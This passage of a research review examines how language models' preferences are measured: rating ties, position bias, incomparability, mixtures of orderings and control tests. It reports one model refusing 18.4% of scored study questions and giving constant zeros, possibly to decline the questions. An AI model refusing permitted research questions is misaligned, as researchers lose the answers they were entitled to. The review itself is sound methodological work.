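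In another experiment, on MT-Bench, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the answer that a judge had liked less, again changing only its style. The judges' direct comparisons then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for preferences derived from ratings. This evidence is weaker because some answers came from old and small models, and a newer model's rewrite may have improved them. A neutral rewrite for comparison would have helped separate the effect of style from that of quality.

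The two positions are compatible if comparisons are more sensitive than ratings to every kind of difference. That sensitivity helps when the options differ mainly in quality but hurts when they differ mainly in style. A judge told to check only the formatting makes a mistake if it favours an answer for being assertive. But a model asked which of two conversations it would rather have may prefer the assertive one, in which case the comparison detects a real preference that the ratings missed. Without outside labels, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which format is right.

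### Five ways of asking about a model's own preferences

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Each model answered through five instruments:

- The model chooses between two described states.
- The model collects points, but doing so carries a cost described in numbers. The score is the level of cost at which it stops.
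- The same task describes the cost in words.
- The model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.
- The model predicts which of two states it would choose.

Hung put the scores from each instrument on a common scale and divided their variance into parts. Some differences between models' rankings of the outcomes appear with every instrument, while others change with the instrument. The differences that change accounted for 87.6% of the variance from both kinds combined. In simulated data with no instrument effect, that share averaged about 28%.

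The 87.6% applies only to differences between models. The models also shared part of their ranking, which appeared with every instrument. With that shared part included and random noise excluded, Hung's figures imply that about 70% of the variation in a model's scores across outcomes changed with the instrument. That is still a lot, but it leaves more room for stable preferences than 87.6% would.

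Similar instruments agreed closely. Across the outcomes, choices correlated at 0.99 with predicted choices, and the two point-collecting tasks correlated at 0.86 with each other. But choices correlated at 0.01 with the point-collecting task that used numerical penalties and at −0.29 with the one that used verbal penalties. Hung notes that a mistake in the direction of the verbal scale could explain the negative correlation. Choices and point-collecting may also measure different things, because a model that stops collecting points at a certain penalty hasn't compared that outcome with any of the others.

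The variance estimates cover only five of the eight models. Hung excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3 because too many of their answers had no usable score. Claude answered zero to every scored question about trading one outcome for another. Constant zeros would make every outcome tie, but they could be a way of declining the question, and Claude openly refused 18.4% of the scored questions in the study.

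None of the five instruments was a plain separate rating, where the model sees one outcome and gives it a number, so the 87.6% isn't an estimate of how often derived preferences disagree with direct choices. Adding a separate rating to the same design would give that estimate for a model's own preferences, provided that the analysis reports ties and reversals separately.

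## What a tie can mean

At least five states can produce equal ratings, and only one of the five is indifference. Claude's constant zeros in Hung's study, for example, have more than one possible explanation.

- *Indifference*: a model that cares only about how many people a donation feeds values two charities equally if each feeds 100 people, and will switch to either one that manages 101.
- *A difference below resolution*: the model values one option more, but the question can't register it, as with many of the score ties in Landesberg's data.
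- *Incomparability*: faced with a moving poem and an elegant proof, a model may neither prefer one nor value them equally, and still favour neither after someone slightly improves the poem.
- *A trained habit of neutral answers*: a model whose developer trained it to stay out of politics may rate every party 5 out of 10, whichever party it would pick if it had to.
- *A mixture of opposed orderings*: a model judges jokes by wit in half of its answers and by warmth in the other half. One joke gets 9s and 3s, the other gets 3s and 9s, and both average 6.

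Researchers often offer answer options that merge these states. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the judge to answer "D" both when two answers are equally good and when it can't decide between them. Counting the Ds therefore doesn't measure how often the judge was indifferent.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have a standard argument for distinguishing incomparability from equality. In Joseph Raz's 1986 version, a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

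Ruth Chang gave the argument its name, and Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses it to question whether "better", "worse" and "equally good" cover every case. With A+ as a slightly improved version of A, it runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A must also be better than whatever is exactly as good as A. Premise 2 is easy to satisfy, for example by raising the lawyer's salary slightly and changing nothing else. Premises 1 and 3 are harder to establish because each is a claim that a difference is absent, and we can observe only that people don't find one.

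Most objections start there, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several. One is that the careers may have a definite ranking that nobody knows well enough to state. Another is that "better than" may be vague, with borderline cases like those of "bald", so that it is neither true nor false that the improved legal career is better than the musical one. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument can't distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability. Derek Parfit took a third view, that some comparisons are imprecise even for someone who knows all the facts.

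Chang accepts the argument but says such options can still be compared. On her view they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and their creativity is too different to be equal, yet we can compare them. Choices alone wouldn't distinguish parity from a complete failure of comparison, so "incomparability" here covers both. Many philosophers would call the broader category "incommensurability".

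The most important objection for measurement is that people's judgments may be imprecise. Suppose someone can judge careers only to within 10 points, and law is worth 70 points to them and music 75. They can't tell which they prefer, and a pay rise that lifts law to 72 won't change that. They still value the two careers differently, and a large enough pay rise would make the difference noticeable to them.

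### Indifference and indecisiveness in choices

Economists have asked whether a person's choices alone are enough to tell indifference from indecisiveness. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that they are, if we drop the usual assumption that choices always reveal a complete ranking.

Eliaz and Ok relax the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a person is willing to take either A or B when those are the only options. The axiom then requires that whenever B is acceptable in a larger menu containing A, A is acceptable too. Now add A+, which is plainly better than A. An indifferent person drops both A and B, because A+ is better than either. An undecided person drops A but may still take B, which violates the weak axiom but is allowed by Eliaz and Ok's weaker one.

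Their approach also defines a model as indifferent between two options only if every third option that beats one also beats the other, and every third option that loses to one also loses to the other. A+ is a convenient third option because we know in advance that it beats A.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, extend this to people whose choices vary. In one of their examples, a person chooses A and B equally often, and A+ and B equally often, but always chooses A+ over A. Someone who randomizes only between equally good options can't produce this pattern, because A+ and A would both have to be as good as B, and therefore as good as each other. Ok and Tserenjigmid find indecision the more reasonable explanation.

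Limited resolution would also explain this. If A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and A+ is worth 2, and the person notices only differences above 1.5, they can tell that A+ is better than A but can't tell B from either.

The method also needs adapting for language models, because it depends only on whether a person ever picks an option, not how often. Someone who picks x over y 99% of the time formally counts as indifferent, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think a strict preference with occasional mistakes is more plausible. They therefore treat the criterion as necessary but not sufficient for indifference. A model that samples its answers at random could meet the criterion for almost any pair of options if asked often enough.

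### Improving both options

A test for language models can avoid part of the resolution problem by improving each option in turn. It starts from a pair for which order-balanced direct choices show no clear winner. (If there is a clear winner, the rating scale caused the tie.)

1. Improve A slightly and ask the model to choose between A+ and B.
2. Go back to the original A, improve B slightly, and ask it to choose between A and B+.
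3. Check that the model prefers A+ to A, and B+ to B.

| State | A+ or B? | A or B+? | A+ or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | A+ | B+ | A+ |
| Difference below resolution | No clear winner | No clear winner | No clear winner |
| Incomparability | No clear winner | No clear winner | A+ |
| Habit of neutral answers | "Equal" | "Equal" | "Equal", or A+ if the habit concerns only pairs like A and B |
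| Mixture of opposed orderings | Little change | Little change | A+ |

Comparing A+, the improved version of A, with A itself helps distinguish incomparability from poor resolution. If the model's choices don't distinguish the two, the improvement was too small for the test to be informative. If they do, but neither improving A nor improving B changes the model's choices between A and B, poor resolution is a much less likely explanation for the tie.

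The reason is simple arithmetic. Let a and b be the latent values, e the size of both improvements, and δ the resolution. The model fails to prefer A+ to B if a + e − b ≤ δ, and fails to prefer B+ to A if b + e − a ≤ δ. Adding the two gives 2e ≤ 2δ, so e can't exceed δ. But then the model couldn't have noticed that A+ beats A. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, improving B by the same amount lifts it to 3, and the model picks B+ over A. Improving only A would have made the pair look incomparable. (The full pattern also violates the second of Luce's conditions for a semiorder.)

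This argument assumes the same resolution for every pair, which is doubtful. A and A+ are nearly the same option, so whatever makes the model overrate one at a given moment probably makes it overrate the other. Thurstone's full formula accounts for this with a correlation r. If both options fluctuate with standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation σ√(2 − 2r).

Suppose σ is 1, the improvement is worth 0.3, and r is 0.98 between A and A+ but zero between either of them and B. If A and B have exactly the same value, the model picks A+ over A 93% of the time but over B only 58% of the time. It takes about 280 answers to distinguish 58% from an even split reliably (80% power at the 5% level), so researchers running a small study could easily mistake this indifference for incomparability. With an improvement of 3, the same model would pick A+ over B 98% of the time. But a large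 enough improvement would also settle many incomparable pairs, since an excellent legal career is better than a miserable musical one. The test can measure how much improvement it takes to move the choice. If the choice barely moves over a wide range of improvements, that is evidence of incomparability but doesn't prove it.

The test also can't easily distinguish incomparability from a mixture of opposed orderings. A+ still ranks above A in each ordering, but each may favour one option in the original pair too strongly for a small improvement to reverse the ranking. We could even call a mixture a form of incomparability if we say that a model prefers an option only when that option ranks higher in all of the model's orderings. Repeated separate ratings may help distinguish the two, because strongly opposed orderings should produce two peaks in the score distribution.

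### What neutral answers show

The evidence so far suggests that when a model is allowed to answer "equal", its "equal" answers carry some information about indifference but don't reliably indicate that it values the options equally.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, both in the abstract and through concrete moral dilemmas. In one version of the questions, the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing.

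For the abstract comparisons, models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Rates varied even more in the dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 usually chose an option, while versions of Mistral 3 8B were neutral in nearly every dilemma. Models also differed in which neutral answer they gave. Qwen3 8B mostly gave "Depends", while Gemma 3 4B gave "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases. "Depends" doesn't mean that the options have equal value, and it doesn't necessarily mean that they are incomparable, since the model may need more details to choose.

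Mahajan and colleagues then left out the neutral answers and ranked the values by the remaining ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the abstract ranking and forced choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. If the model had given neutral answers on random pairs, leaving them out would hardly have raised the correlation. It probably gave them mostly on pairs where a forced answer would have predicted its other choices poorly. That pattern fits indifference, but also weak preferences and incomparability.

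When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few choices remained. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 95% of them, only six pairs are left for ranking all sixteen values.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. They asked GPT-4o about every pair among 11 countries, in both orders, with three repeats. GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, but it favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint.

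Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the question format creates much of the apparent preference. Their warning about forced choices is fair, but the midpoint answers don't establish that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because a model trained never to rank nationalities would give the same answers. A version of the small-improvement test that compares 11 lives in one country with 10 in another could help distinguish indifference from trained neutrality. An indifferent model should save the 11, while one trained to stay neutral might still choose the midpoint.

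A model can also report that a user is neutral but not choose neutrally on the user's behalf. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models simulate users who liked or disliked risk. The prompt also said that the user had no particular preference between vivid and muted colours, and the models reported this correctly. Yet when Ren and colleagues changed only the user's attitude to risk, choices such as that between a tangerine phone case and a pewter one shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite colour preference, shifts this large occurred in at most 3.6% of scenarios.

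A shift like this doesn't by itself contradict indifference. Someone who doesn't care about colour still has to pick a phone case, and may as well pick the one that matches their mood. Another result is harder to explain by indifference. When the models chose between investment funds, irrelevant colour labels on the brochures changed the measured effect of risk preference by 25.5 percentage points, although the user's attitude to risk should have settled the choice. But the models were playing a described user, so the result may not apply to their own preferences.

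### Mixtures of orderings

An even split over many answers can hide strong preferences that cancel out. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this in seven open-weight models. The models made forced choices between all pairs of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options and replaced the usual labels with random ones.

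Their statistical model extends Bradley-Terry in two ways. It allows several orderings, each with its own latent values θ, and it allows some choices to be coin flips:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here π_k is the share of answers that follow ordering k, and α_k is the share of coin flips within it.

Suppose two orderings each produce half the answers, with no coin flips, and A beats B 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other, so the pooled choices split evenly. If A then improves by 0.3 on the latent scale, its pooled share rises from 50% to only 52.7%. The same improvement would raise it to 57.4% if A and B had equal value in a single ordering. Reliably detecting the smaller change would take about 2,700 answers, compared with about 350 for the larger one.

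Chawla and colleagues measured the *effective number* of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering accounts for all answers and 2 when two orderings each account for half. For the runaway-car dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest figures may be unreliable, because the method allowed at most five orderings and recovered them poorly in simulated data that contained five.

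Human answers to the dilemmas give an example of opposed orderings. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Pooling the two gives a weaker preference between children and executives than either component has alone.

A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also produced about three orderings when ranking cities by population, even though that ranking has one right answer. Denver came third in two of them and 41st in the most common one, so the model's errors about Denver seem to follow a consistent pattern.

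In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as Bradley-Terry with a single ordering, and it often did better for the dilemmas and half-lives. Chawla and colleagues also tested whether a single ordering plus noise could explain the choices, and rejected this in almost every case. But their test assumes that the noise is equally large for every option. The version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each option its own standard deviation σ, and one option with a large σ can make the test reject a single ordering even when there is no mixture.

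Cycles among majority choices are stronger evidence, because no version of Thurstone's model with normal noise can produce them. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish mixtures from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that no evidence other than the choices yet confirms the orderings.

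### Whether models recognize incomparability

If models could reliably say when two options have no ranking, researchers could just ask them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested a simpler skill by giving GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B written lists of someone's preferences and asking questions that the lists didn't always answer.

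In one task, four models chose between bundles of items. If a person ranks four items from first to fourth, that ranking doesn't determine whether they prefer the first and fourth together or the second and third together, because the first bundle contains both the best item and the worst. All four models nearly always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when it was the only item in that bundle and the other bundle had 20. Their answers seldom included a statement that this was an assumption.

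In another task, the models had to work out whether a set of pairwise preferences implied a ranking of two given items. Claude and Gemini tended to name a winner when the preferences didn't imply one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS often declared items incomparable when a longer chain of preferences connected them. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped Gemini, but led Claude to choose it even when the ranking was clear.

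These questions concern missing information about someone else's preferences, so a model could fail them and still find some options incomparable by its own preferences. But they show that a model's answer of "equal" or "can't decide" depends on its reasoning and on the options available, so neither answer reliably indicates incomparability.

Ratings have a related problem when several scores are reasonable for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to criteria that allow more than one valid interpretation. A joke at someone's expense might deserve a 2 or a 4 for harmlessness, depending on whether teasing counts as harm. A rater who can give only one score has to choose an interpretation, and people and models can choose different ones.

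Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every score they consider reasonable. In tests with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges chosen using the usual single ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using these sets. The sets would also make some ties easier to interpret. If 3 and 4 are reasonable for one answer, and 4 and 5 for another, both may receive a 4 even though the second answer's set is higher. Two answers with the same wide set would more plausibly be equal, but could still be incomparable.

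### Has anyone run the test?

No published study appears to have run the full small-improvement test on a language model. Economists find it hard to separate strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness even in people, and *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) calls this a challenging task.

Some studies of LLMs report a score for "completeness", the property that incomparability violates, but their scores measure something else. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the total probability a model gives to valid answers and finds near-perfect completeness for most models. A model that always answers "A" or "B" would score well on this measure even if every pair were incomparable for it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks each question twice with the options swapped, which mainly detects order effects.

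Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did the closest work, in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, forming a ladder. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. MINT Lab's slides for the project, also titled *Incoherent Values?*, give the main results. When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they ranked them correctly 97.3% of the time. Models also compared each step with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. The share of choices for the ladder option should never fall as that option improves, but this held only 59.5% of the time on average, and 80.1% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, which did best.

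This closely resembles the pattern for incomparability, because the models could recognise the improvements but didn't weigh them consistently against a different kind of outcome. Noise could also produce it. The alligator example had 20 trials per step, and if a model's true share were 50% at all seven steps, the observed share would fall at least once between steps about 99.8% of the time. We should therefore expect failures of this strict standard wherever the true share is nearly flat, whether the cause is incomparability, a mixture of orderings or a coarse sense of the difference. Ajayi and colleagues also find that models are more coherent when they reason before answering, which suggests that some of the failures are errors of judgement.

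These ladders already contain most of the materials for the small-improvement test. A researcher would need to pick the pairs where a model's choices split about evenly, write improved versions of the fixed alternatives too, and check whether the model chooses each option more often when it is improved.

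## Experiments that probe a tied pair

When two options receive the same separate rating, a researcher can ask the model about the pair in other ways. The possible explanations of the tie predict different answers, so each of these steps can rule some of them out:

1. *Repeat the separate ratings and compare the averages.* If one option's average is reliably higher, the printed scores tied because of rounding or chance.
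2. *Have the model rate both options in one prompt*, in both orders. If the same option scores higher each time, the model can tell the two apart, and the tie arose because it rated them separately.
3. *Ask for an order-balanced forced choice.* If the model mostly picks the same option in both orders, neither position bias nor chance explains the choice, and indifference becomes unlikely.
4. *Compare each option with the same third options.* If A clearly beats a third option and B doesn't, A and B aren't equal in value, even if direct choices between them split evenly.
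5. *Run the same steps on control pairs*, in which the two options are identical or paraphrases of each other. A difference between A and B counts as evidence only if it is larger than the differences within control pairs.

If none of these steps reveals a difference, the model may be indifferent or the options may be incomparable. The small-improvement test is meant to distinguish these cases.

Averaging repeated ratings breaks ties even between options of equal value, because two noisy averages rarely come out exactly the same. Landesberg had a judge score each of four answers five times on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties added little information. A simple control is to rate one option many times, split the ratings into two random groups, and compare the groups as if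 they belonged to different options. Joint ratings need a control too, because a model that sees two options may score them differently just because there are two.

### Identical and paraphrased pairs

The simplest control for direct choices is to show the model the same text twice. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, did this with two judges that could answer "tie". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "tie" in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in all 400, which suggests that neither has any position bias.

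But this control may be too easy, because a model can notice that two texts are identical. Zhao and colleagues also compared pairs of answers with the same content, where only one had source labels and citation markers. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. The order of the answers now also affected their choices, especially for Claude and DeepSeek.

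Identical pairs are more useful in a forced choice. Only position can affect the answer, so how often the model picks the first option measures the position effect directly. Paraphrased pairs show how much wording alone can change a choice. They work well for a model's own preferences, since "You receive a kayak" and "Someone gives you a kayak" describe nearly the same outcome. When the model is judging texts, a paraphrase may be better written, so people should check the pairs first.

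A judge may prefer one candidate under some wordings of a question and the other candidate under different wordings. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that always picks candidate A under half of the prompts and candidate B under the rest. Its pooled choices split as evenly as those of a judge that picks at random under every prompt.

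Telling these cases apart requires repeated answers to each prompt in each order. As a control, Feng and colleagues gave different labels to identical prompts, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two answers per prompt and order, the usual estimate for one Qwen model was still 0.041, because random variation between answers was counted as an effect of wording. A correction based on how often repeated answers agree brought the estimate to −0.005.

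### Direct choices between tied answers

Landesberg applied a version of the third step to thousands of tied ratings. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four similar answers to each. Three came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them under a different system prompt, and the fourth from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5's ratings tied in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference labels tied in 16.1%. This difference alone doesn't show that GPT-5 missed real differences between answers, because labels on a finer scale tie less often even if the extra detail is noise.

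The direct choices are better evidence. On the 3,662 pairs where the ratings tied but the labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. If it was always right when it detected a difference and guessed otherwise, it must have detected a difference in 57% of the pairs, since 0.57 + 0.43/2 = 0.785. The share is higher if it sometimes detected a difference but disagreed with the label.

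Indifference can therefore explain at most about 43% of these ties. By the same calculation, the limit is about 67% where the labels were close together and 12% where they were far apart. These limits all assume that the order of the answers was unrelated to the labels, and Landesberg doesn't report asking about each pair in both orders.

The low rate of "tie" answers in the direct comparisons (3.9%) is weaker evidence, because the prompt told GPT-5 to choose unless the answers were "truly indistinguishable", which almost forced a choice. About 520 of the 7,000 pairs compared tied in both the ratings and the labels. The published totals imply that GPT-5 still named a winner in at least 60% of these. It may have noticed differences that the labels missed, or it may have chosen only because of the prompt.

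Direct choices also did worse than ratings in a stricter test, where the judge compared all six pairs among four answers to find the best one. Landesberg measured *recovery*, which is 0% for picking at random and 100% for always picking the best answer.

| Test | Prompts | Recovery, ratings | Recovery, direct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, all six pairs | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5, all six pairs | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |
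| GPT-5, some pairs missing | 3,741 | 20.7% | 51.3% |

The last row shows the opposite result, but almost none of its prompts had all six comparisons, and the GPT-5 test that did include all six pairs was small. The safest conclusion is that direct choices can reveal differences between items with tied ratings, but don't always lead to a better final selection.

Landesberg also tested whether the number of score levels causes the ties. Rounding the ratings to 20 levels left the tie rate almost unchanged, at 65.2% instead of 65.1%, but this is weak evidence because GPT-5 already used only about 20 different scores. A more informative calculation holds the judge's noise constant. Going from continuous scores to 20 levels lowers recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while going to five levels lowers it to 40.8%, so having 20 levels need not be a serious limitation.

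Results from other judges support this. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's ratings tied in 24.8% of pairs, compared with 55% to 61% for four other judges. GPT-5.2 also had the highest recovery, at 69.4%. The answers evidently differed enough for a judge rating them separately to detect many of the differences.

### Order consistency when human scores are equal

A judge that picks the same text in both orders may have a preference, even if people gave the two texts the same score. *Pair Difficulty Matters* tested this with 200 school essays that human graders had scored from 1 to 6. Six judges compared pairs of essays in both orders, and 28.2% of the pairs had equal human scores.

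A judge that ignores the essays will still sometimes pick the same essay in both orders. If it picks the essay shown first with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This control rate is 50% without position bias and lower with it. The table compares it with the observed consistency. The control rates are calculated from each judge's consistency and its overall tendency to favour the first or second essay when its two answers conflict.

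| Judge | Control rate, equal scores | Equal scores | One point apart | Two or more points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 49% | 74% | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 62% | 73% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 44% | 65% | 76% | 94% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 48% | 77% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17% | 19% | 32% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 78% | 81% | 95% |

Five of the judges were well above the control rate on essays with equal scores, so something in the essays influenced their choices. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, whose 19% is about what it would reach by ignoring the essays and usually picking the first. For essays two or more points apart, it reached 53% against a control rate of 39%, so larger differences did affect its choices.

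Consistency above the control rate is evidence against indifference, but it doesn't show that one essay is better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* points out that equal scores on a six-point scale can hide a real difference in quality. The judge may have picked up on such a difference, or it may have responded to something the graders rightly ignored.

The control for position effects has to come from the same task, because an effect measured on one question may point the wrong way for another. When GPT-5.4 mini's answers conflicted after the two texts swapped places, it had picked the first text both times in 97% of cases when judging which text was easier to read, but in only 3% when judging essays.

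### Stable choices based on style

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs built so that "tie" was the right answer. When the two answers were identical, no judge favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. But when one answer was plain prose and the other presented the same content with headings and lists, every judge picked the formatted version more often, by 10 to 76 points. These margins are averages over both orders, so position can't explain them.

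Formatting might make an answer easier to read, which would be a good reason to prefer it. In a check on 30 of the pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate.

Length affected the judges differently. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models favoured the longer one by 24 to 44 points, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. If a judge consistently chooses one of two tied texts, researchers should therefore check whether that text is longer or has more formatting, and repeat the test with versions matched for length and formatting.

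Telling the judge to ignore style is a less reliable remedy, because the instruction itself can create ties. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of answers with the same correct conclusion, where one answer left out or weakened a reasoning step. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek picked the complete answer at least 99.5% of the time.

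A stricter prompt told the judges to look at correctness first, use completeness as a tiebreaker and give no credit for citations or polish. Claude then answered "tie" 28.5% of the time, DeepSeek 21% and GPT-5.5 only 1%. The strictest prompt told them to answer "tie" if two answers differed only in reasoning detail or style, and ties rose to between 85% and 98%. These judges could tell the answers apart, so their "tie" answers reflected the instructions.

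### How a position effect hides a preference

Asking in both orders removes position bias from the average, but it can remove most of the preference as well. Suppose a model values x more than y by d, and coming first adds b to an option's apparent value. Both are in units of the noise in a single comparison. Under Thurstone's model, the model picks x with probability Φ(d + b) when x comes first and Φ(d − b) when y comes first. The order-balanced rate is the average of the two:

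$$P(x) = \frac{\Phi(d+b) + \Phi(d-b)}{2} \approx \frac{1}{2} + d\,\varphi(b)$$

φ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve, and the approximation holds for small d. The density is 0.399 at b = 0 and 0.0044 at b = 3, so a position effect of 3 makes the order-balanced rate about 90 times less sensitive to a small preference than it is with no position effect.

The table gives the exact rates at which the model picks x.

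| Latent gap d | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% | 53% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 84% | 74% | 58% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 98% | 92% | 75% | 58% |

At b = 3, a preferred option that would otherwise win 84% of choices wins only 51%. A researcher would need very many answers to tell this from an even split.

Turning off random sampling makes the problem worse. Without noise, the model picks by position whenever b is greater than d, so every such pair splits exactly evenly. Feng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they lowered the sampling temperature of Qwen3.6-27B to zero. Its repeated answers to the same prompt became almost identical, but groups of four votes, two in each order, tied more often.

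More noise can make a preference easier to detect. Doubling the noise halves both d and b in these units, so a gap of 1 and a position effect of 3 become 0.5 and 1.5. The model then picks x 57% of the time instead of 51%.

Analysing the two orders separately is better still. With d = 1 and b = 3, the model picks x 99.997% of the time when x comes first and 2.3% when it comes second. These probabilities correspond to values of 4 and −2 on the normal curve. The average of the two values is the gap, d = 1, and half their difference is the position effect, b = 3. Repeated answers rarely give a good estimate of such extreme probabilities, but token probabilities can.

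Researchers often record a tie whenever a judge picks a different winner after the order of the two answers is swapped. Soumik applied this rule to LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better, and found that agreement with the correct labels fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Agreement fell partly because the scoring counted every tie as an error.

### Does always answering "A" express indifference?

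Mazeika and colleagues saw this habit in GPT-4o on pairs where it had no clear preference, and they interpreted it as indifference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B" instead.

Part of their evidence is that fitted utilities predict held-out choices better if the researcher averages over both orders. But the utilities contain no term for position, so averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the position effect, even if the model had a weak preference in all of these pairs.

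In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. This shows that the answers depend on the options and that "always A" appears where the values are fairly close. It doesn't show that GPT-4o values $3,000 and the car equally, because any gap in value smaller than the position effect would produce the same answers.

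Asking about more sums would be a better test. Suppose GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders for every sum from $2,000 to $6,000. If it prefers more money to less, it can't be indifferent between the car and all of these sums, so most of the "A" answers would hide a preference. If the answers instead switched from the car to the money within a few dollars of $3,000, indifference would be a good explanation.

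Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, provide further evidence against reading these answers as indifference. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas without a right answer, such as workplace trade-offs, and collected 40 one-letter answers to each, half with the options in one order and half with them reversed. They called a dilemma *locked* if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders.

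An indifferent model that answers at random would lock on about 34% of dilemmas, or 6 of 18. Claude Opus 4.8 locked on 11 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on all 18. Claude Sonnet 5 locked on 9, which is too close to chance to be clear evidence. Won and colleagues then asked these three models again through other software and with reasoning enabled. The average split is calculated from the index they report.

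| Model | Locked dilemmas, original | Locked, reasoning enabled | Average split, original | Average split, reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 22% | 67:33 | 82:18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 17% | 74:26 | 84:16 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 100% | 22% | 53:47 | 82:18 |

Under the new conditions, the models mostly favoured one option regardless of its letter. If the locked answers had reflected settled indifference, the models should have stayed close to an even split.

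However, the hidden-preference formula doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's results. In the original test it answered "B" 95% of the time, which corresponds to a position effect of about 1.6. With that effect, a latent gap of 1 would produce a split of about 63:37. The observed average of 53:47 is about what sampling noise alone would produce, so the content of the dilemmas seems to have had almost no effect on its answers. DeepSeek may not have weighed the options at all until it could reason about them.

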